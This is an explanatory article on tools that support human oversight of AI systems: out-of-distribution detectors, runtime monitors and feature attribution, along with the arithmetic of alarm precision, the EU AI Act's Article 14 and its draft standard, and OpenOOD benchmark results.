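# Tools for supervising AI outputs: runtime monitors, out-of-distribution detection and feature attribution

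## What a human supervisor has to notice, and three kinds of tool

Human oversight of an AI system means watching it in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. Organisations assign people to this work because a system that did well in testing can still fail later, on a kind of case that its developers never collected or after its surroundings have changed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The supervisor may be a doctor, a fraud analyst or an engineer, and often faces more outputs than anyone could check from scratch.

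Three kinds of tool are meant to help human supervisors. Outlier and out-of-distribution detectors measure how far a new input is from the system's training data. Runtime monitors check a system's inputs, internal state or outputs while it runs, and raise an alarm when a check fails. Feature attribution methods (the best known are LIME and SHAP) quantify how much each part of an input contributed to one output.

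### The supervisor's task

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a general framework for human oversight with a hospital system that reads CT scans of the head and outputs, for each scan, the probability that the patient has a bleed inside the skull. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight is judged by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Because it must be deliberate, somebody has to hold the role and be trained for it, so a colleague who happens to spot an error doesn't count.

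A supervisor monitors, assesses, decides and intervenes in a repeating loop. For example, a radiologist notices that the system has marked a harmless calcium deposit as blood, considers what the mistake could mean for the patient, decides to override the output and changes the report. In the framework, monitoring succeeds only if the supervisor gets the right information in time, notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the supervisor needs authority, skill and a remedy available at that moment. Detectors, monitors and attributions can improve the monitoring, but they do not help a radiologist who lacks permission to override the system.

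Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single outputs from oversight of trends. Real-time oversight acts on one case before it does harm, as when the radiologist corrects a report. Systemic oversight can draw on data from days or weeks, and leads to retraining, redesign or a change in how people use the system. A clinical safety officer might find that missed bleeds have become more common since the spring, and a committee might then restrict the system to certain groups of patients. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts. The layers need different tools, because a slow fall in accuracy can't be seen in a single scan, and a monthly chart comes too late to help the patient being scanned.

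Without tools, a supervisor may not have time to check every output well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to find the errors in student tests that an AI system had graded. The tests covered two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one, and they found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the system was weak and looked there, or when they concentrated on borderline grades. An alarm on doubtful cases would support this selective checking. It also risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because a supervisor who relies on alarms may stop looking at the cases that raise none.

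### Is this input unlike the training data?

Suppose the developers of the scan reader trained it on scans of adults from three hospitals. The training distribution is the population of cases those scans came from. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, such as a scan of a small child, comes from a different population. An outlier lies far from most other inputs but may still belong to the training distribution. For example, an adult with an enormous bleed is rare, but the three hospitals treat such patients too.

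An input can also be out-of-distribution (OOD) without being an outlier. If the hospital opens a children's ward, scans of children may soon make up a third of the day's work and no longer stand out from the rest, although all of them are unlike the system's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two tasks by procedure. Outlier detection picks out the observations in a collection that differ markedly from the majority, whereas OOD detection compares each new input with a distribution that the training data fixed beforehand.

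Their survey also distinguishes two ways an input can differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but the possible answers stay the same. For example, a new scanner may produce grainier images, but each patient still either has a bleed or does not. In a semantic shift, the input is a new kind of thing, such as a knee scan sent to the wrong queue, and none of the system's possible answers is right. Most research on OOD detection concerns semantic shift, because engineers generally want a system to cope with changes in appearance. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it can be sensible to reject anything that deviates from the training data.

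A detector turns this comparison into a number for each input, the OOD score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The system's own confidence can serve as this score, but it is misleading if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They still found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so comparing it across inputs helps detect the unfamiliar ones.

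### Is the system behaving as it should?

An unusual input does not always lead to a wrong output. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network was right on 94% of the original test images and on 80% of much brighter versions of them. A detector that rejected every brightened image would therefore discard about four correct answers for each error it caught, and one that accepted every original would miss the 6% that the network got wrong. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should test a monitor on whether it catches the system's mistakes, and treat unfamiliarity as a rough stand-in for them.

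A runtime monitor can look for mistakes more directly. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built one for a commercial bleed detector whose internals they could not inspect. They trained five other models to do the same job, ran all of them on each scan and counted how many agreed with the commercial product. All five agreed with a correct output on 1,479 of the 2,919 scans. At least one disagreed on 1,302 scans, of which the product was wrong on 454 and right on 848. On the remaining 138 scans, all five models made the same error as the product, so the monitor missed it. Most of these scans were hard for every model because they showed either an extremely faint bleed or something that closely resembled one.

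Agreement between models checks one case at a time. Over longer periods, the concern is drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes three forms. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when the new scanner arrives. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to correct answers, as when the hospital adopts a new definition of which tiny bleeds count. Label drift is a shift in the predictions, as when the system starts to report bleeds more often. An engineer who had the correct answers could see the damage from any of these as a fall in accuracy. Often the correct answers aren't available, and according to the review, monitoring teams then watch for shifts in the inputs and predictions instead.

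When an alarm goes off, the system needs a fallback, which may be a simpler controller, a safe state such as a stopped vehicle, or a person. In the hospital, the fallback is the radiologist, who reads the scan without using the system's output.

### What drove this output?

The scan reader may also be right for a bad reason. If one of the three training hospitals treated most of the emergencies and printed its name in the corner of each image, the name would predict bleeding in the training data despite being medically irrelevant. A feature like this is called a shortcut. Outputs that depend on it can be correct for years on familiar inputs without triggering an alarm.

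Feature attribution is meant to expose this. Applied to a scan, it gives each region a number for its contribution to the output, and a high number on the printed name would be a warning. LIME gets these numbers by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour near that input. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory that divides a total among contributors by averaging what each of them adds. With both methods, the numbers are useful only to the extent that they match what the system computes, a property known as faithfulness. An attribution also has no threshold of its own, so somebody has to look at it, know which features the system shouldn't rely on, and draw the conclusion.

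In practice the three families overlap. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats OOD detection as one of three kinds of runtime monitor, and illustrates all three on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks stated operating limits, such as those on the aircraft's position and angle. The second, the OOD monitor, compares each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The third looks for signs of error in the network's internal values after the network has processed the image. Dario and colleagues would put most published "OOD detectors" in this third group, because they rely on the network's internals or outputs, and an anomaly there may come from a strange image or from a failure of the network itself.

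Attribution and monitoring can also be combined. A monitor in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) checks for the internal features on which the landing system relies and discards the prediction if they are absent. Fang and colleagues applied Shapley values to their own monitor, using 281 scans that radiologists had described in detail. When a scan showed a bleed, the bleed's volume had the most influence on whether the five models agreed with the product, while the leading factors in the other scans were brain volume, the patient's age and the rotation of the image.

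### The arithmetic of alarms

Four quantities describe how well an alarm works. Unusual cases are the positive class, meaning the cases the alarm should detect. The detection rate is the share of unusual cases that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases that do. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that are raised by unusual cases. AUROC summarises how well the scores separate unusual cases from ordinary ones across all thresholds.

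The scan reader might serve a large group of hospitals and handle 10,000 scans a day, of which 50 are unusual. Its detector catches 95% of the unusual scans and falsely flags 5% of the ordinary ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual scans | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Ordinary scans | 497.5 | 9,452.5 | 9,950 |
| All scans | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

The supervisor receives about 48 true alarms and 498 false ones, so fewer than 9% of the alarms are justified. At two minutes an alarm, the day's checking would take 18 hours. The cause is the rarity of unusual scans: 5% of a very large group outnumbers 95% of a very small one. With p for the share of unusual cases (the prevalence), D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

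alarm precision = (p × D) / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

It also shows that cutting the false alarm rate would help more than raising the detection rate. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% lifts precision to 49%, while raising detection to 100% lifts it only to 9.1%. Low precision also leads to what *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) calls alarm fatigue, in which people start to ignore true alarms after many false ones.

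Precision measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to precision in another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a single detector reached a precision of 100% on a pool of data where every case was positive, and 91% on a pool where 82% of cases were. On a third pool, where about one case in ten was positive, its precision was 18%, which is almost exactly what the formula predicts and far below the average of about 95% for the first two pools. Prevalence can also change which tool looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images and calculates that, if 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the alarms from one detector would be correct, against 13% for an ensemble whose false alarm rate is about nine times higher.

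The same calculation works for the scans that Fang and colleagues studied, with "unusual" replaced by "the product was wrong". If any disagreement among the five models counted as an alarm, the monitor would catch 77% of the errors, raise an alarm on 36% of the correct outputs and have a precision of 35%. Fang and colleagues chose stricter thresholds for advising radiologists to distrust an output. At least three of the five models had to disagree when the product reported a bleed, and all five had to when it reported none.

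AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unusual case a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. AUROC does not depend on how common unusual cases are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to the supervisor's workload. If the scores of ordinary and unusual scans follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of 99%, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose paper helped establish the measure in this field, already cautioned that it is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other.

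AUROC also doesn't reflect the choice of threshold, which someone must make before the unusual inputs arrive. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) set one image detector's threshold so that 5% of ordinary images raised an alarm, then tested it on three collections of out-of-distribution images. The detector missed 4% of the first collection, 11% of the second and 51% of the third, which consisted of photographed house numbers, even though its AUROC on that third collection was 90%.

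Readers have to check which class a paper calls positive. Yang and colleagues describe evaluation with ordinary cases as positive, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that use each convention and some that never state their choice. The choice changes the meaning of a common benchmark figure, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. If unusual cases are positive, a value of 20% means that one ordinary scan in five sets off an alarm, or 1,990 false alarms a day in the example. If ordinary cases are positive, it means that one unusual scan in five goes undetected, or ten a day.

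Similar arithmetic applies to alarms about trends, but with days instead of scans. A statistical test for drift with a 5% false alarm rate, run once a day, will give a false alarm about once every 20 days. If an engineer runs it separately on 20 independent properties of the scans, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 64%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) measured the effect over 30 days of monitoring. The population stability index, a widely used measure of change between two samples, raised alarms nearly every day when daily batches had fewer than 200 cases. A standard correction for repeated testing, which requires stronger evidence from each test, greatly reduced false alarms from three other detectors but also made them less likely to detect real drift.

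## The European Union's human oversight rule and its draft standard

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services, and AI inside certain regulated products. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For the scan reader, the provider would be the software company and the deployer would be the hospital.

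The current text of Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five abilities, (a) to (e), that the supervisor must have "as appropriate and proportionate". The article names no technique for any of them, so matching tools to these abilities requires interpretation.

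### The five letters

Letter (a) requires that the supervisor understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Documentation and training help the supervisor understand the system. A radiologist should know, for example, that the provider trained the scan reader only on adults. For monitoring, an OOD detector could flag a child's scan as an anomaly, a different result from a second model could reveal a dysfunction, and drift monitoring could show that performance has begun to decline. But the article doesn't define these terms or set a detection rate, so a provider might argue that a monthly table of error rates is enough.

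OOD detection is also relevant to a duty outside Article 14. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, points out that Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Deployers must also suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. A detector would give a hospital some evidence that its scans still resemble those the provider intended the system to handle.

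Letter (b) requires only that the supervisor "remain aware" of automation bias, and a radiologist can know about the bias and still give in to it. None of the three types of tool provides this awareness, and alarms can encourage the bias. Explanations might reduce the bias or worsen it, and experiments with clinicians have tested which.

Feature attribution fits letter (c) best. Under it, the supervisor must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". LIME and SHAP are such tools, and so is a note explaining that about seven in ten scans given a probability of 70% contain a bleed. Because the clause says "for example" and "available", it is hard to read as a requirement to supply attributions. Faithfulness also matters because the interpretation must be correct, and a radiologist who reads an unfaithful attribution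 exactly as the manual instructs will still misunderstand the output.

Under letter (d), the supervisor must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Detectors and attributions can only help the supervisor decide when to do so. Reversal can be much harder than the other options. A radiologist can correct a report before anyone acts on it, but if the report has already led to an unnecessary operation, nobody can fully undo the operation.

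Letter (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A runtime monitor can trigger the same halt automatically, and may do so faster, but it cannot replace the button because the article gives a person the power to stop the system.

Only paragraph 5 of the article prescribes a particular procedure. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

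### Application dates and missing standards

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives them in its October 2026 update, are:

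| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI embedded in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 14 is in section 2, so the postponement applies to it.

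Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it, systems that conform to the standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard referenced in the Official Journal was EN 18286:2026, on quality management, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development that month. In late November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho,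 called for more openness about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026. DIN, Germany's national standards body, published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and DIN describes it as not specific to any sector. DIN sells the draft and publishes the table of contents for free.

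The draft standard's table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In their ordinary sense, these terms mean that a person examines outputs after the event, steps in when an alarm goes off, or watches the system as it runs. OOD detectors and runtime monitors fit most naturally under alert-triggered intervention, so the arithmetic of false alarms applies fully to that category. Drift statistics suit retrospective review.

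The compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example of retrospective review in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column in Pharmaceutical Online. A drug manufacturer used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents, and its quality team approved every rating, each of which looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they saw that one site's incidents had never rated above medium. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. Without words such as "sterile" in the input, the tool gave low ratings, even to some high-risk incidents. The packaging site's incidents were out-of-distribution inputs, which the quality team had not noticed when approving the ratings.

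Before the three categories, in a part about risk management, the draft has a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", next to clauses on the reaction timeframe and "overload and conflict". For example, a system that approves card payments acts within a fraction of a second, too fast for a supervisor to stop an individual payment. The practical options are an automatic check with a fallback, or human review afterwards. The clause's heading shows that the drafters have recognised the problem, but not which of these remedies, if any, they would accept.

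The draft standard has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The first repeats letter (b). The second goes further than the article, which requires awareness but doesn't mention testing. Judging by the page numbers, the testing clause takes up less than a page, while the rules for remote biometric identification take up about two. The testing clause could require an experiment with real users, but it has little room to describe one.

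The rest of the contents follow Article 14 closely. For letter (c), the draft has clauses on support for interpreting outputs and on training material. For letters (d) and (e), it has one clause each on disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving to a safe state. Outliers, drift and feature attribution do not appear in any heading.

### Spain's advice on deliberate errors

Until the standard is ready, companies can consult a guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025). It grew out of a Spanish pilot in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. The guide has no legal force, and the agency plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus. For human oversight, the guide refers readers to Part 1 of the European standard, but DIN now lists Part 1 as covering only logging.

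For letter (b), the agency recommends training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one of its two running examples, a system for proposing insulin doses proposes an unsuitable dose on the basis of abnormal blood values. The doctor passes by spotting the problem, marking the proposal as wrong and entering the correct dose. In the other, an official has to notice that a proposed welfare payment does not fit a family's income and needs.

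AESIA restricts this mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake. The deployer can run it before launch and again as a training exercise, with data similar to what the system will process in use. The restriction limits what the test can measure. Doctors in a training session probably suspect that some doses are wrong, but they may not on a busy afternoon after 300 correct proposals. A good result therefore shows that doctors can recognise a bad dose, but it is weaker evidence that they will look for one in live use.

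For letter (c), the guide recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, in language suited to each reader. It also recommends counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the output to be different. For example, a family could learn when the system would have accepted its application. The guide mentions no specific detector or attribution method.

For letters (d) and (e), AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It is wary of reviewing actions afterwards in high-risk uses, because some harm to fundamental rights is hard to reverse. The recommendation to validate every action is hard to reconcile with the experience of Faas and colleagues' participants, who worked under time pressure and preferred selective checking. In its guide, AESIA also asks for a record of both the system's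 proposal and the person's final decision, which makes it easy to calculate how often people override the system. A rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking, and inserting deliberate errors helps to distinguish between the two.

### Checklists or experiments

How an auditor should test whether oversight complies with Article 14 is disputed. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of approaches, from checklists to experiments. With a checklist, an auditor might check whether the supervisor has received adequate training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. In an experiment, supervisors would monitor the system for a set time, and the auditor would measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

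Checklists are cheap and familiar from other product rules, but a system can meet every item on one while its supervisors miss most of the errors. Langer and colleagues add that a list can never be complete, since it could always include more items, such as the supervisor's skills or the length of shifts. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the assessment.

Part of the disagreement comes from Article 14 itself. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to *enable* the supervisor to do certain things, and an inspector can verify much of that from the product and the training records. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but only evidence about people's performance can show that they would press it in time.

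That evidence is hard to gather. Langer and colleagues point to the need for specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and to the difficulty of applying results from one setting to another. A software update or a change of staff may call for a new test. A precise estimate also requires many errors. If a supervisor catches 18 of 20 errors, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If one output in a hundred is wrong, the supervisor would have to check about 2,000 outputs to meet 20 errors, which takes 67 hours at two minutes each. Inserting deliberate errors into one output in ten would cut this to under seven hours, but might also make the supervisor more alert than usual. Comparing two interfaces takes even more data. By the usual statistical conventions, researchers would need about 200 errors for each interface to reliably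 detect an improvement from 80% to 90%.

Both methods are hard to apply to some requirements, such as fairness. An experimenter can count missed bleeds because later scans or expert readings can establish the right answer. But fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so there may be no agreed list of unfair outputs for the supervisor to find.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong about whether people catch errors. It would be safer to choose which systems need an experiment based on the harm they could cause, in keeping with Article 14's requirement that oversight measures match the risk.

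### Flexible or specific wording

The main argument for Article 14's broad wording is that it covers many kinds of systems. Supervising an autonomous vehicle may require hours of vigilance, as Langer and colleagues note, while people overseeing hiring or credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning. A law that required OOD detectors would do little for someone overseeing hiring, because a system can score an ordinary application unfairly.

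Others argue that broad wording gives too little guidance. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and that a company could justify its choices after the fact as the best possible. Uncertainty is also hardest on small businesses, which cannot afford a compliance department. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to carry out the duty, how to enforce it or who is responsible. Some financial regulators doubt that a human check on decisions should carry so much weight. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that overall accountability matters more.

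Draft rules for drug manufacturing are more specific. *Annex 22* is a joint project of EU inspectors and PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates that extends well beyond the EU. It would cover AI in manufacturing steps that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Where applicable, manufacturers should use techniques such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps to show which features drove each decision during testing, and someone must review those features before approving the test results. If the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided". In operation, the manufacturer must regularly check whether inputs still fall within the range the model was meant for, using defined measures of drift. This check should catch cases like Bhandari's packaging site.

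However, specific rules can become outdated quickly. The July 2025 draft excludes generative AI from these critical uses. By June 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had announced a workshop on a risk-based approach to generative AI in medicines manufacturing, to inform the same annex. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA (2026) expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. The annex was still a draft in early November.

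A rule can also leave the choice of tool open but specify what an organisation must measure, as draft Annex 22 does in two places. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well people did the job before. If the manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person will make the final decision, it should monitor that person's training and consistency as it would in any other manual process.

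## Detecting unfamiliar images: the OpenOOD benchmark

Draft Annex 22 would require drug manufacturers to check that inputs still fall within the range a model was meant for. Such a check requires a score for how unfamiliar each input is, and researchers have developed most of these OOD scores on image classifiers. Photographs are convenient for this because it is easy to train a classifier on some kinds of object and test it with others. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods on OpenOOD, a public benchmark for such tests. The best methods detected images very different from the training classes well but were much worse at detecting images that resemble those classes, and no method was best on every test.

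### Scores from the classifier's outputs

An image classifier works in two stages. A deep network turns the image into a list of numbers, its features. (ResNet-50, a widely used network, produces 2,048 of them.) A final layer then combines the features into one number for each class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If f_c is the logit for class c, the probability of that class is

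p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

where the sum runs over all classes. The classifier outputs the most probable class. It has no option for "none of these", so a picture of a bicycle gets one of the known labels too.

The oldest score is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, the maximum softmax probability. It treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity:

softmax score = 1 − max_c p_c

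Suppose a classifier can recognize only planes, cats and trucks, and its developers set the alarm to go off when the softmax score exceeds 0.2, meaning confidence is below 80%. The logits below are invented.

| Picture | Plane | Cat | Truck | Output | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 6 | 2 | cat, 97.6% | 0.024 | −6.0 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | truck, 50.6% | 0.494 | −2.7 |
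| Dog | 0 | 7 | 1 | cat, 99.7% | 0.003 | −7.0 |
| Cloud | −3 | 2 | −2 | cat, 97.6% | 0.024 | −2.0 |

For the cat, the three exponentials are 2.7, 403.4 and 7.4, so the probability of "cat" is 403.4 / 413.5, or 97.6%. The bicycle's logits are close together, so its confidence is only 50.6% and the alarm goes off. The model confidently mistakes the dog for a cat. Fur and legs distinguish cats from planes and trucks, so a dog provides strong evidence for "cat", in this case stronger than the real cat does. Any threshold that flags the dog therefore also flags the cat.

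The cloud illustrates a different weakness. Each of its logits is four lower than the cat's, which suggests little evidence for any class, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two pictures get the same score. The energy score keeps the overall level:

energy score = −log Σ_c exp(f_c)

The score is roughly the negative of the largest logit. An alarm set at −4 catches the bicycle and the cloud but still misses the dog, which has the most familiar-looking score of all.

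### Scores from the features

Other scores skip the logits and compare the image's features with those of the training images. For the Mahalanobis distance, developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features normally vary around those averages and how they vary together. If z stands for the new image's features, then

Mahalanobis score = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

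This score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of normal variation. If the features vary independently, a feature that is 5 away from the average adds 25 to the score when its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10. The method assumes that every class forms an oval cloud of the same shape.

The nearest-neighbour distance needs no such assumption. Developers store the features of the training images, scaled to length one, and measure how far the new image is from the k-th closest:

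nearest-neighbour score = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

An image in a sparsely populated area of the feature space gets a high score. Using the k-th nearest neighbour instead of the first prevents one odd training image from making its surroundings look familiar. The system needs memory to store the training features and time to search them for every input.

Activation shaping (ASH) changes the features before the final layer uses them. It sets the weakest ones to zero, for example the lowest 90%, and recalculates the logits and the energy score from the rest. In one version, ASH-S, it also enlarges each feature that it keeps:

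new value = old value × exp(S₁ / S₂)

S₁ is the sum of all the features and S₂ is the sum of those kept. If the strongest 10% make up half the total, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. The idea is that a few strong features provide most of the evidence for a known class, while many weak ones can add up to a misleadingly high logit.

### Training with example outliers

All five scores work with a finished classifier. Outlier exposure instead changes the training. Developers collect images that belong to none of the classes and train the classifier to be undecided about them. The training minimises

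average loss on familiar images + α × average loss on outliers

where the loss is the usual penalty for giving the target a low probability. The target for a familiar image is its label. For an outlier it is an equal probability for every class, so a bicycle would count as one third plane, one third cat and one third truck. The weight α sets how much the outliers matter.

If the outliers included dogs, this training would probably correct the confident error in the table. But it is hard to choose outliers that resemble the images the classifier will later receive. Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped mainly when the test images were similar to the outliers used in training. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, outlier exposure had the best AUROC of any method for near-OOD images, some of which came from a source close to the training outliers. For far-OOD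 images, several methods that used no outliers did better.

### How OpenOOD compares methods

Before OpenOOD, researchers chose their own test images, and some reported results only on the collections where their method did well. Some tests were also too easy. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the benchmark's first version, reports that scores on certain collections already exceeded 99%. Version 1.5 sets the same test images for everyone and adds large-scale tests. The largest test uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and includes 45,000 test images from those classes.

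The unfamiliar images come from five other collections. SSB-hard (49,000 images) and NINCO (5,879 images, checked by hand) form the near-OOD group. The far-OOD group consists of nature photographs from iNaturalist, close-ups of textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O. Many methods have settings to adjust, such as the share of features that ASH removes. Earlier researchers sometimes tuned these settings on the test images, which inflates the results. OpenOOD provides separate images for tuning.

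Zhang and colleagues reported these AUROC values, in percent. They used a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet-1K and a smaller ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| Method | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 89.7 |
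| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| Outlier exposure | not tested | not tested | 94.8 | 96.0 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH is the best of the five scores, and Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing for near-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, ASH is the worst of the five and nearest-neighbour distance is the best. Outlier exposure does better than all five on CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet-1K because they could hardly find training outliers that did not overlap with the test images.

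The gap between near and far on ImageNet-1K results partly from how the groups were defined. Its 1,000 classes are too varied to judge which outside images are semantically close, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections by how hard they were for detectors to identify as unfamiliar. They sorted the CIFAR-10 collections by content: the near group shows other objects in similar photographs, and the far group consists of digits, textures and scenes. The gap on CIFAR-10 is smaller, but it is in the same direction for every method in the table.

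The two tests use different networks and different images, so either could have caused the change in ranking. Changing the network alone can change the ranking. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) repeats the ImageNet-1K test with a Swin transformer, a newer type of network. Softmax averages 82.5% across the five collections and ASH averages 45.4%, which is worse than guessing. An engineer who picked ASH for its result on ResNet-50 and then upgraded the classifier could end up with a detector that tends to rate familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones.

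OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds altered images of the known classes, such as blurred photographs and drawings, and counts them as familiar. On ImageNet-1K, this lowers most detectors' near-OOD AUROC by more than ten points. Softmax falls from 76.0% to 60.8%. Many detectors evidently react to an unusual style as well as to an unknown object. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fault, because a person would still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. But the classifier often mislabels the altered images, and its accuracy falls from 76% to 54% when they are included, so an alarm on a blurred photograph may be useful to a supervisor.

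### Results since 2023

These figures describe methods from 2023. The online leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers six tests and 40 methods, but its only news item is the launch announcement from June 2023. More recent results are in individual papers, many of which use image-text models.

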